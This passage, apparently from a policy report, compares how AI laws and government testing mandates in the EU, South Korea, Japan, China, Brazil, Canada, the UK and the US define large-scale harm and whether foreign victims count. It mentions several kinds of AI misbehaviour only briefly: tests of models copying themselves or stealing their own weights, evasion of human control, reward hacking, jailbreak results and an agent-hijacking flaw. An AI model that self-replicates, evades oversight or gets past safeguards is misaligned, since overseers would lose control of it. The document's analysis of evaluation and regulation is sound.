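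For providers that follow the Code, this removes most of the uncertainty about Article 3(65). The remaining uncertainty is about how to measure a risk once it is on the list. A provider has to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, then decide whether the risk is acceptable. It could count only harm in the Union and accept a risk that would look unacceptable if it counted harm to everyone. The Code does not encourage this, but a provider could cite the phrase "at Union level" in Article 55 to defend it. Counting only harm in the Union would change the estimate for a contagious pathogen less than one might expect, because an outbreak that threatens millions of people elsewhere also threatens Europe.

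The Act's wording matters most for a provider that has not signed the code of practice. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. A non-signatory must show in some other way that it meets Article 55, and it can argue directly about what Article 3(65) requires. Signing also has a limited legal effect. Hacker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that signatories benefit from a presumption of compliance with the Act. But in the recitals of the 2026 amendments, the European Union states that codes of practice do not grant a presumption of conformity, although providers can still rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance.

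### The Digital Services Act's narrower wording

EU lawmakers had used the term *systemic risk* two years earlier, in the Digital Services Act of 2022, which covers online platforms and search engines. Its strictest duties apply to those with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, about a tenth of the population. Article 34 requires them to assess "any systemic risks in the Union" that come from their services. It lists four kinds: illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to elections and public security, and harm to health, minors and well-being.

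The Digital Services Act covers only risks within the Union. If posts on a social network helped to incite killings in Ethiopia, the law would not require the company to assess that risk, even if the company had its European headquarters in Dublin. But within the Union, the law counts harm whether or not it affects a market. Hacker and colleagues point out that the Digital Services Act and the AI Act rest on the same article of the EU treaties, which lets the Union harmonize national rules for the internal market. The shared legal basis therefore didn't force lawmakers to mention the market in the AI Act's definition of systemic risk.

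Someone defending foreign victims could use this comparison to argue that lawmakers knew how to write "risks in the Union" and chose different words for AI models. A provider could answer that "Union market" and "at Union level" express the same limit in other words, and that nobody involved in the AI Act seems to have proposed a wider one.

The AI Act and the Digital Services Act also overlap when a company puts a model into a large platform or search engine. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, the Act's obligations for the model should be presumed fulfilled if the platform already manages its risks under the Digital Services Act, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the Digital Services Act does not cover. A platform could therefore use an assessment limited to the Union to satisfy its AI Act duties. Someone who wanted it to consider victims outside the Union would first have to show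 that the risk to them was systemic under the definition in Article 3(65).

### Running Cases A and B

All 200 deaths in Case A occur outside the Union, while 5 of the 60 in Case B occur inside it. The Act sets no casualty threshold, so whether either case counts as a systemic risk depends on how the Act is read and on whether the provider assesses the particular outbreak or the model's ability to help someone cause one.

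| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Market reading, this outbreak only | probably does not count | arguable |
| Harm reading, this outbreak only | counts if *public health* includes health abroad | probably counts |
| Either reading, the model's capability | counts | counts |
| Code of Practice | counts | counts |

The first row is the least certain, because even five deaths could have a significant impact on a market of about 450 million people. The anthrax letters sent in the United States in 2001 killed five people, and the FBI estimated the total damage at more than $1 billion. Buildings closed, postal services had to decontaminate their equipment, and people were afraid to open their mail. A deliberate release that killed five people in the Union could have similar effects, particularly if 55 others were dying of the same disease elsewhere. In Case A, the effect on the market would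 depend mostly on which country was hit.

A provider will usually have to do the assessment in the third row, because the Act requires it to consider a risk before the harm occurs. Like a developer under the state laws, it cannot predict which countries an outbreak would reach, so it has to allow for a release in Rotterdam or an infected passenger on a flight to Rome. Either would have a significant impact on the Union market, however that phrase is read.

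The territorial wording could still change the result if the danger was by its nature confined to places outside the Union. Examples are an attack on equipment found only abroad and a model unusually good at producing propaganda in a language that few people in the Union speak. A signatory to the Code would still have to assess both, under the cyberattack and manipulation headings, but a provider that had not signed it could argue that neither was a systemic risk.

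### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission can now fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, in addition to using its powers in Articles 91 to 93. As of early December, it does not appear to have announced a fine, a formal order or proceedings against any such provider. Four months is a short time for a regulator of this kind, and requests for information need not become public.

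For models placed on the market before August 2, 2025, providers have until August 2, 2027 to comply with the rules. Newer models had to comply from the start.

The Digital Omnibus also gave the Commission's AI Office supervision of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of those that are part of the largest platforms and search engines. The office can inspect these companies' business premises only in the Union, and most of the largest developers have their main laboratories in the United States. To supervise those developers, it will have to rely largely on documents, access to the models, and the serious-incident reports that providers send it.

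## How other countries' AI statutes describe the harm they guard against

The EU AI Act applies to any company that sells in the Union, but it may not count victims from every country. Legislatures elsewhere have also had to decide which companies to cover and whose harms to count, and most have been clearer about foreign companies than about foreign victims. South Korea's law is the closest to the American and European ones because it also uses computing power to determine which models it covers.

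### South Korea's safety duty

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, which some translators call the AI Framework Act, in December 2024. It took effect on January 22, 2026, the date given in FPF's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, a guide by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. Article 32 contains its duty on safety. A recent account of that duty is BSA's *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026), a letter in Korean to the science ministry from a software industry group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI. The duty applies only if an AI meets three conditions:

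- its training took at least 10^26 operations, the same figure as in the US state laws;
- it uses the most advanced AI technology;
- it poses a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, physical safety and fundamental rights.

A company with such a model must identify, assess and reduce the model's risks over its whole life cycle. The company must also run a system for monitoring and handling safety incidents, and send the results to the science minister.

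The third condition, the harm clause, sets no numerical threshold. *Broad* could refer to the number of people harmed or the number of places affected, and under the second reading 200 deaths in a single country might not qualify. But the condition, like the US and EU definitions, concerns what the model could do, and a model that can help a novice make a pathogen threatens far more than 200 people.

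The clause doesn't mention nationality or place. In Korean it uses *saram*, the ordinary word for a person. A summary by the Taiwanese university NYCU translates two other definitions in the Act. It defines an "affected person" as a person whose life, physical safety and fundamental rights an AI product significantly affects, while the definition of "AI ethics" refers to protecting "the rights and interests of citizens". So lawmakers could have written "citizens" when describing the people whom AI harms, but did not. This argument resembles the one about "Californians" in California's findings.

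Fundamental rights are tied more closely to the country than life and safety are. BSA notes that Articles 10 to 37 of the Korean constitution cover much more than life and safety, including equality, choice of occupation, privacy and property. The constitution words most of these as rights of "all citizens", although the Constitutional Court has extended some of them, such as human dignity, to foreigners. If an AI system wrongly refused someone in Kenya a loan, that person would have trouble claiming a right under the Korean constitution. A death from a pathogen would not have to involve a constitutional right, because the clause lists life separately.

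The Act also has a category called *high-impact AI*. Article 2 lists the areas in which these systems operate and defines several of them through other Korean statutes, according to *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. These cross-references limit the areas to what Korean law governs. Drinking water, for example, means production under the Drinking Water Management Act, which does not govern a treatment plant in Nairobi. Article 32 has no such references in BSA's summary, so its safety duty might still cover a model that could disable foreign water plants.

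### What would count as an incident

In 2026 the science ministry drafted a notice on how companies should carry out Article 32. According to BSA, the draft defines *risk* as the likelihood and severity of harm to a person's life, physical safety or fundamental rights. A *safety incident* occurs when a malfunction of the AI, or something similar, turns such a risk into actual harm or seriously harms public safety. Companies would have to make a first report within 24 hours of learning of an incident.

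BSA objected that these definitions had no concrete criteria. It could not tell whether harm to the "body" had to be physical, or how a company should distinguish a reportable incident from an inaccurate answer. It also warned that companies might assess fewer risks so as to have less to report. It proposed a threshold of death, serious injury or substantial property damage, which would bring the notice closer to California's law. Its proposals on the definition all concern the severity of harm, not where the victims are.

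The draft would make Case A harder to classify, for a reason unrelated to borders. The model gives expert help to a group that asks for it, so a company could say that nothing malfunctioned. The words "or something similar" could support the opposite answer, particularly if the group got around a safeguard. The company would have had to assess the risk of such deaths beforehand, but it might not have to report the 200 deaths afterwards.

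These definitions may change. BSA asked the ministry to wait for an expert group, set up in March 2026, that is reviewing the whole Act. BSA expects the group to consider whether computing power is still the right test and whether Article 32 covers models or the finished systems built on them.

### Binding foreign companies and protecting foreign people

Article 4 of the Korean Act covers conduct abroad that affects the market or users in South Korea. NYCU compares this to the reach of the EU's AI Act. Article 36 requires large foreign companies without a Korean office to appoint a representative in the country. This may apply to companies with at least one million daily users in South Korea, or with worldwide revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $660 million) in the previous year.

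Lawyers call rules like Article 4 extraterritorial because they bind companies abroad. A developer in San Francisco has to obey Korean law so that people in Seoul are safer. A law protects people abroad when it makes a developer guard against deaths in Nairobi, whether the developer is in Seoul or San Francisco. The EU's Digital Services Act binds American platforms but covers only risks in the Union. A statute could instead bind only domestic companies and make them consider everyone their products might kill, in any country.

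Article 4 does the first of these. Whether the Act also does the second depends on Article 32's harm clause, but Article 4 could limit how far that clause extends. Article 4's test applies to conduct, while New York's applies to models and the EU's to providers that enter the market. If a San Francisco company sells one model in both Seoul and Nairobi, its sales in Seoul clearly affect Korean users, but its sale to a group in Nairobi might not. The company could then argue that its Korean duties don't extend to the Nairobi sale.

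The argument is weak against the duty to assess risks, because the company has one model and must assess that model's whole life cycle. It is stronger against a duty to report an incident that happened entirely abroad. A company that trains and sells its model from Seoul could not use the argument at all. As the law is written, that company would have to consider Kenyan victims even if all its customers were in Kenya.

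In practice the ministry may not pursue such a case. Digital Today, a Korean technology news site, reported in January 2026 that officials would investigate companies only in exceptional cases, after deaths, human rights violations or "national damage". Deaths abroad would qualify, but an agency planning so few investigations would probably start with deaths at home. Officials also promised at least a year without fines. The largest fine under the Act is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, which would matter little to a company that can afford 10^26 operations.

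### Japan's citizens

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 is mainly meant to encourage the technology, and it has no computing threshold, casualty threshold or penalties. Article 3(4) of the English version, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025), states that AI developed or used for wrong purposes may facilitate crime, leaks of personal information, copyright infringement and other problems "harming citizens' peaceful daily lives, and their rights and interests". Article 16 requires the government to analyze cases in which AI has infringed citizens' rights and interests, and then give companies guidance and advice.

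Japan's Article 16 is the clearest case so far of a harm clause tied to a country's own people, and it defines them by citizenship rather than territory. It would cover a Japanese engineer who died in an outbreak in Nairobi but, read literally, not a Brazilian factory worker in Hamamatsu. The government is unlikely to read it so literally, because Japan's Supreme Court held in 1978 that most constitutional rights extend to foreigners in the country. Courts have no comparable reason to extend *citizens* to foreigners who have never been to Japan.

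Case A therefore falls outside both articles unless some of the 200 victims are Japanese. In Case B, the five deaths in Japan would be enough, since neither article sets a minimum. But the result would be a government study and advice. Article 7 requires businesses to cooperate with the government's measures, but the Act sets no penalty for those that refuse.

Other articles refer to the world beyond Japan. Article 3(5) sets the aim of contributing to the peace and development of "Japan and the international community", and Article 13 requires the government to write guidelines in line with international norms. One such norm is the code of conduct for advanced AI that the G7 countries agreed in 2023, when Japan held the chair. Under the code, developers should address how their systems could help people obtain biological weapons, and this isn't limited to any country's victims. Guidelines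 based on the code could cover Case A, though companies would follow them voluntarily.

Japan's Act does not mention foreign companies, but Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, a lawyers' guide, reports that discussions in the national legislature made clear that the Act is expected to apply to them. If so, the law covers foreign businesses but describes harm only to Japan's own citizens.

### China's rules and incident grades

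China regulates AI through several narrow instruments. Scholars have proposed a general statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)*, which AGORA lists as not enacted. The main binding text on chatbots and similar products is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023.

Article 2 of the Measures covers services offered to the public in mainland China and explicitly excludes companies and institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. Foreign companies that serve people in China are covered too, and under Article 20 the internet regulator can have their services blocked if they break Chinese rules. A Hangzhou company that sold a model only to customers in Africa would have no duties under the Measures, however dangerous the model was. Korea's law would impose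 duties on a Seoul company in the same position.

Article 4 prohibits content that endangers national security and interests or damages the country's image, along with other content that Chinese law bans. Providers must also not harm the physical or mental health of "others", a term with no geographic limit. Article 4 sets no minimum number of victims for any of these harms. In Case A, where the model is on sale in China, a provider whose model explained how to make a weapon would probably break the rules by producing the explanation, regardless of the deaths that followed.

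China does use numerical thresholds for cybersecurity incidents. Reporting rules that took effect in November 2025 include a guide that sorts incidents into four grades. An incident is in the top grade if, for example, it exposes the personal information of more than 100 million citizens or causes direct losses of more than 100 million yuan. That is about $14 million, roughly one-seventieth of the $1 billion threshold in the US state laws. Another measure is the share of a single province's population whose work and daily life the incident disrupts, so a blackout in Kenya would not count under it.

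The guide would not cover Case A or Case B, because a cybersecurity incident has to damage networks or data, and a pathogen damages neither. Chinese law grades workplace accidents by deaths, and under State Council rules from 2007, an accident that kills 30 people is in the highest category. China's rules on generative AI do not use that scale.

Article 2 of China's Data Security Law of 2021 makes people liable for processing data abroad in ways that harm China's national security, its public interest, or the lawful rights of its citizens and organizations. Foreigners can be liable under this clause, but it does not cover harm done to them.

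### Two bills that listed serious harms

Brazil's Senate passed a general AI bill, number 2338 of 2023, in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, which can amend it. Article 31 of the bill as introduced would require companies to report serious security incidents, and the Senate kept that duty. These incidents include risks to people's life and physical integrity, interruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, and serious violations of fundamental rights. The list sets no numerical threshold, and a risk to life counts even if no one dies.

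The list also doesn't specify where the harm must occur. But Article 1 of the Senate's text describes the bill's subject as the governance of AI systems "in Brazil", which is ambiguous in the same way as Article 1 of the EU's AI Act. Foreign victims might count if the system was in Brazil. The reference to fundamental rights again introduces a territorial limit, because Article 5 of the Brazilian constitution guarantees them to Brazilians and to foreigners "residing in the country". Brazilian courts have extended these rights beyond that wording, mostly to foreigners who were in Brazil or before its courts. Case A probably counts under the item on life, which doesn't depend on who holds constitutional rights.

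Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was part of a larger bill that lapsed in January 2025 when the government ended the session of Parliament. Section 5 defined *harm* as physical or psychological harm to an individual, damage to an individual's property, or economic loss to an individual. This definition covered harm to even one person, anywhere.

Section 39 would have made it a crime to supply an AI system knowing that it was likely to cause serious physical or psychological harm, or being reckless about that, if the harm then happened. The drafters left *serious* undefined. A developer might have been reckless if it sold a model without safeguards after seeing test results showing that the model could teach a novice to make a pathogen.

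Canadian criminal law could also have covered foreign victims. In *Libman v. The Queen* (1985), salespeople in a Toronto telephone room had persuaded Americans to buy nearly worthless mining shares, and the buyers sent their money to Central America. The Supreme Court of Canada allowed a prosecution for fraud in Canada, even though all the victims lived elsewhere, because the offense had a "real and substantial link" to the country. If a group had used a Toronto developer's model to kill 200 Kenyans, and the model's help had caused the deaths, the developer would have been in a similar position. A San Francisco developer that sold the same model to the same group would not, even if it also sold the model in Canada, because those sales would hardly link the deaths to Canada. AIDA would therefore have protected foreigners from Canadian companies much better than from foreign ones.

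### The United Kingdom's general laws

The United Kingdom tests frontier models through its AI Security Institute but has no statute on them, so Parliament has not defined which of their harms count. Some general UK laws do define large-scale harm, and some of those definitions, but not all, are limited to harm within a particular territory.

Section 1 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the law on preparing for disasters, defines an emergency to include an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare "in a place in the United Kingdom". In 2015 Parliament added section 3ZA to the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which makes it a crime to cause serious damage through unauthorized acts on computers. It covers damage to human welfare "in any place" and to the economy or national security "of any country". Someone in Leeds who used an AI model to break into a foreign city's water treatment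 system and poison the water could go to prison for life, even if nobody in Britain was in danger.

Section 3ZA has the plainest wording for counting harm abroad in any of these countries' laws, and it takes only three words. But it applies to the hacker and would rarely cover the company that trained the model. It also doesn't cover Case A, because growing and releasing a pathogen does not involve breaking into a computer.

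The Online Safety Act 2023 is closer to the Korean and Chinese pattern because it binds foreign companies to guard against harm in the UK. Under section 4, it can cover a foreign online service if, among other tests, there is a material risk of significant harm to "individuals in the United Kingdom".

| Text | Number for the harm | Whose harm the wording covers | When a foreign company must comply | Case A |
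|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, AI Basic Act, Article 32 | none | people, with no place named | its conduct affects the Korean market or users | probably counts as a risk, doubtful as a reportable incident |
| Japan, AI Promotion Act, Articles 3(4) and 16 | none | citizens | probably when it does business in Japan, but with no penalties | does not count unless victims are Japanese |
| China, Interim Measures, Article 4 | none | national security and interests, and the health of "others" | it serves the public in mainland China | the model's answer probably breaks the rules, whatever the deaths |
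| China, cybersecurity incident grades | top grade above 100 million yuan or 100 million citizens' data | mainly the Chinese state, society and economy | it operates networks or online services in China | does not count, since no network is damaged |
| Brazil, Senate bill, duty to report incidents | none | people, with no place named | unclear, since the bill covers AI systems "in Brazil" | probably counts |
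| Canada, AIDA, sections 5 and 39 (lapsed) | one person | any individual | a real and substantial link to Canada | could count for a Canadian developer |
| United Kingdom | no frontier statute | no frontier statute | no frontier statute | no frontier rule to apply |

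## How national-security mandates narrow what governments test for

The United Kingdom has no frontier AI statute, but ministers decide which dangers the government looks for in frontier models when they set the AI Security Institute's mandate. The US government does the same for its own testing center. These mandates work somewhat like a harm clause. Testers have limited staff and often only a few weeks with each model, so a danger outside the mandate will probably go untested, and officials won't learn how serious it is. Since 2023, both governments have moved their mandates toward national security.

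### The word "national" in the 2023 order

The first detailed US wording is in *Executive Order 14110*, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. It defined a *dual-use foundation model* as a large, general-purpose model that could perform well at tasks posing "a serious risk to security, national economic security, national public health or safety". The order gave three examples: helping non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

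Most of the quoted phrase comes from the 2001 definition of critical infrastructure, which the Hawley–Blumenthal bill also borrows. In that definition, even *security* without "national" in front of it means American security. The order's examples are broader because they describe what a model can do, wherever its users live. California lawmakers later used a similar list of dangers without the word *national*.

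Developers had to give the federal government their safety-test results for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold the states later adopted, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Until officials had written guidance on testing, the results had to cover biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and a model's ability to copy itself, among other things. None of these items had a geographic limit, but the Secretary of Homeland Security then had to tell the president which types of models might present weapons risks "to the United States".

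One guiding principle of Biden's order was to ensure that AI "benefits the whole world", and he wanted to promote safety measures with other countries, including competitors. This was a diplomatic aim, and it added nothing to the list of things developers had to test. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress.

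### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Under Biden, the Commerce Department set up a US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gave the center a mandate based on national security, although Lutnick also complained in it that officials had used national security as a guise for "censorship and regulations".

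CAISI was to lead unclassified tests of capabilities "that may pose risks to national security", focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list omits evasion of human control, the third example in Biden's definition. The words "such as" leave room for it, but it did not fit easily under "demonstrable" in 2025, when it was much easier to show that a chatbot gave dangerous chemistry advice than that a model might escape.

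The rest of the mandate the Commerce Department set out mostly concerns rivalry with other countries. The center has to assess adversaries' AI systems, look for hidden backdoors in them and track international competition. It also has to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". No item covers the danger American systems might pose to people abroad. If Kenya required American developers to test their models in Kiswahili before selling them there, the center might have to argue against the rule.

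CAISI continued the old institute's testing, but a center with the same staff and methods can still choose different dangers to test for. Some supporters of the institute thought little had changed. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called CAISI a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name" in a statement that MacKenzie published for the group.

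The center changed its name again in 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its NIST web page lists nearly the same tasks as before, with "SI" in place of "AI".

### A federal threshold for hacking

Trump went further with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). According to iTnews' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models*, he postponed the signing planned for May 21 because he didn't want to weaken the United States in its competition with China. He signed the order on June 2.

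The order requires agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides how capable a model must be to count as a *covered frontier model*. The order contains no computing threshold, so a model trained with 10^27 operations could fall outside it if it were bad at hacking. The law firm Ropes & Gray's briefing *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that the decision belongs to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST.

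Developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this scheme to create a mandatory license. The Congressional Research Service warned that the scheme would have gaps if major developers stayed out or the criteria were too narrow.

The order is meant to confront "any and all threats to our country", as part of what Trump called an "America First cybersecurity effort". Under the order, officials should help operators of critical infrastructure "such as rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" get access to defensive tools and, where appropriate, to the covered models. The order doesn't explicitly limit the trusted partners to American organizations, so a developer and the government could agree to include a foreign bank. But nobody in the program is responsible for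 protecting a hospital in Nairobi that runs the same software as one in Nebraska.

The pathogens in Cases A and B would not affect whether a model met the threshold, even though 5 of the 60 victims in Case B die at home. A model that helped the group would be a covered model only if it was also good at hacking. The most capable models usually are, so the program might include the model because of its hacking ability, and the classified process could miss its knowledge of biology. Developers can still have that knowledge tested through the NIST center.

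### The British institute's new name

The British government created its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Its stated mission was to minimize surprise "to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It was to examine risks ranging from bias and misinformation to people losing control of AI completely.

Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected its focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all of which involve a person misusing a model. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* reports that the institute would no longer work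 on bias or freedom of speech, and that it would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, the interior ministry. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* describes that team's subject as crime and security issues "in the UK".

In his explanations, Kyle spoke of protecting citizens and did not use the word "humanity". He told reporters that any government's main job was to keep "its citizens" safe (Fortune, 2025). In a written statement to Parliament, he named "safeguarding Britain's national security" and protecting citizens from crime as the principles that would drive policy. His broadest promise, quoted in Silicon Republic's *UK's AI Safety Institute renamed to reflect new focus*, was to protect "our citizens, and those of our allies".

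Kyle didn't define "allies", and the category is an odd one for this purpose because an AI-assisted outbreak can spread regardless of treaties. Kenya might qualify because it hosts a British army training unit, but Sudan seems unlikely to. On a literal reading of Kyle's wording, Case A would concern the institute if the 200 victims were French but not if they were Sudanese.

Opinions differed on how much the change mattered. Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, told the press that it had focused on security from the start. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* included Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on data and AI, among the critics.

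The institute's later work mostly supports Kyle on loss of control. In April 2025, it published RepliBench, a set of 65 tasks that measure whether a model could copy itself without permission, for example by buying computing power or stealing its own weights. The best model tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded more than half the time in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, though the models struggled with cloud providers' identity checks. That July, the institute and partners including Canada's AI Safety Institute started a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under control. The institute's first trends report, in December 2025, covered chemistry and biology, cyberattacks, self-copying, and social effects such as persuasion. These publications mainly describe what models can do and don't estimate how many people might die in Britain or elsewhere.

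The table compares the wording of the five mandates.

| Mandate | Whose safety the wording mentions | Dangers it names |
|---|---|---|
| US order, 2023 (revoked) | the nation's security, economy and health; the whole world only as a general aim | chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of control |
| UK institute, 2023 | the UK and humanity | bias, misinformation, misuse, loss of control |
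| UK institute, 2025 | British citizens and those of allies | chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse |
| CAISI, 2025 | US national security | cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons |
| US order, 2026 | "our country" | cyberattacks |

### How a mandate becomes a test and a test becomes a report

Lutnick named chemical weapons in the mandate, so they show how the US process works. The center has a chem/bio team that runs tests "to understand impacts on national security", according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. It also has a partnership with Scale AI, which produces training and test data. In October 2026, Scale published DualChem, the partnership's first test. It has 600 expert-written questions whose answers could help either a legitimate chemist or a poisoner.

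Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the questions, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported. The best models answered about 67 percent correctly. Models usually answered even when they identified a question as dual-use. Scale's research lead said the aim was to measure how much a novice could gain from using a model.

This test does not depend on where the novice or the victims live, because chemistry is the same everywhere. The mandate's national limit affected only the choice of subject, and chemical weapons threaten people in every country.

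The limit has more effect after testing. The center's frontier assessment team considers the "national security consequences" of what models can do and writes its reports and memos for "US government stakeholders". In May 2026, the center signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, after renegotiating earlier ones to match Lutnick's instructions. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. Experts from other federal agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and some testing is classified.

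The developer and several parts of the US government see the test results, but a country whose people the model endangers has no right to them. The mandate does not forbid the center from warning a foreign government, but no one at the center is responsible for deciding when it should.

Loss of control is less prominent in this system than chemistry. NIST's careers page lists six teams, and none has it as a stated subject, although the agent security team studies *reward hacking*, in which a system gets a high score without doing the task as intended. But in October 2026, the center joined the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA in publishing voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents take significant actions without being told to, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

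The mandate also affects which results the public sees. The center has published assessments of named Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. In an earlier evaluation, from September 2025, it tried a common method of getting around safeguards on DeepSeek's models. The most secure of them complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. The results were useful to DeepSeek's users in Africa and Asia, who probably outnumber its American users. Lutnick used them to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

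Less has been published about American models. The White House finalized the testing framework under the 2026 order by early August but kept it confidential, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the companies nor the government has to publish results or even disclose who took part, CBS reported. The NSA's deputy director also does not say which companies were participating in DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal agencies in September to get the details. A White House spokesperson replied that even unclassified material was not something "we are going to broadcast" to everyone, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*.

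### Why security testing may protect foreigners anyway

For the most lethal dangers, a government that cares only about its own people has to run nearly the same tests as one that cares about everyone. The states could argue, in answer to *Edgar*, that testing whether a model can help make a pathogen addresses a danger to Kenyans too. Testing whether a model can copy itself also addresses a danger to people everywhere, because a system that rents its own servers can rent them in any country. The institute in London therefore has good reason to study this ability even if it considers only Britain's safety.

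Fixing the flaws these tests find may also protect foreigners. In 2025, CAISI found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates websites on a user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent could, in about half of attempts, have taken control of the computer session it was using. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of CAISI's report. The company had no reason to limit the fix to Americans, so users in Nairobi got the same repaired product without any action by their government.

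The cybersecurity clearinghouse in the 2026 order could have a similar effect. Treasury and other agencies are supposed to find software flaws with AI companies' help and coordinate the distribution of patches. Banks and hospitals around the world run much of the same software, so a patch that an agency wants for a community bank in Iowa will usually reach a bank in Mombasa too.

This argument holds only if the ability that endangers foreigners also threatens people at home, since testers will otherwise have no reason to look for it. The government must also allow the remedy to be used abroad. A company wants its products to be used in other countries, but an intelligence agency may not want to share its secrets.

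### Where the protection stops

The first condition fails when a danger is local. Cassava feeds hundreds of millions of people in Africa, but American farmers grow almost none. A model that could help someone engineer a cassava disease might contribute to a famine without threatening US national security. A team testing whether models can help engineer wheat diseases might find some of the same ability, since the laboratory methods overlap, but it would have no particular reason to check the rest. Britain's institute is in the same position. Propaganda designed to start ethnic violence in one region of Ethiopia would also be hard to fit into its mandate, which concerns British citizens and their allies.

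The second condition has failed before, in a case unrelated to AI. Former officials told the Washington Post that the NSA discovered a flaw in Microsoft Windows and kept it secret for years because it was useful for spying. Hackers stole the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw and published it in 2017. Microsoft had released a patch by then, but many organizations had not installed it. Weeks later, the WannaCry attack used the tool and spread to about 150 countries. It disrupted roughly a third of the hospital organizations in England's National Health Service, so the secret hurt patients even in a close US ally.

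The NSA now has a reason to use frontier models to find similar flaws. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 2026 order aims to assess how models might serve both defensive and offensive cyber operations. Three days after signing it, Trump issued a memorandum that called for making the most advanced models widely available to "national security professionals". If a test showed that a model could shut down power stations in an adversary's country, the agency might see the model as a weapon as well as a danger. Harm to the people who depend on those power stations would count against using the model only as far as the laws of war and American policy protected them. State laws leave a similar gap because they exclude lawful federal activity.

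A government that wants to use a dangerous model also wants to stop others from using it, so it has reason to demand strong security for the weights and strict controls on customers. These measures would make it harder for a terrorist to use the model against people in any country, but they would not protect foreigners from the government itself.

A national-security mandate therefore seems a good substitute for a mandate to protect everyone against pandemics and self-copying models, but a poor one for cyberattacks, because a state can gain from a flaw that hurts people elsewhere. The 2026 order's threshold covers only cyberattacks.

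### What the institutes share with each other

Cooperation between governments could fill some of these gaps, since a danger confined to Kenya is a national security matter for the Kenyan government. The British and American institutes have the closest relationship. In 2024 they agreed to share information, then jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They assessed both models' abilities in biology, cyberattacks, software development and AI research, and published their findings. In 2026, NIST listed another joint exercise by the two institutes on its news page.

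The US Commerce and State Departments hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The first members, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In one joint exercise, members tested two models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu, and found that safeguards were often somewhat weaker in other languages than in English. An institute that worked only on threats to American users would have had little reason to run that test.

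The network later dropped "safety" from its name, as the American and British institutes had, and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. It recently published a list of key practices and open questions on measurement. Such methods help a small institute run its own tests on models that are already on sale, but do not give it early access to a model or to another government's results.

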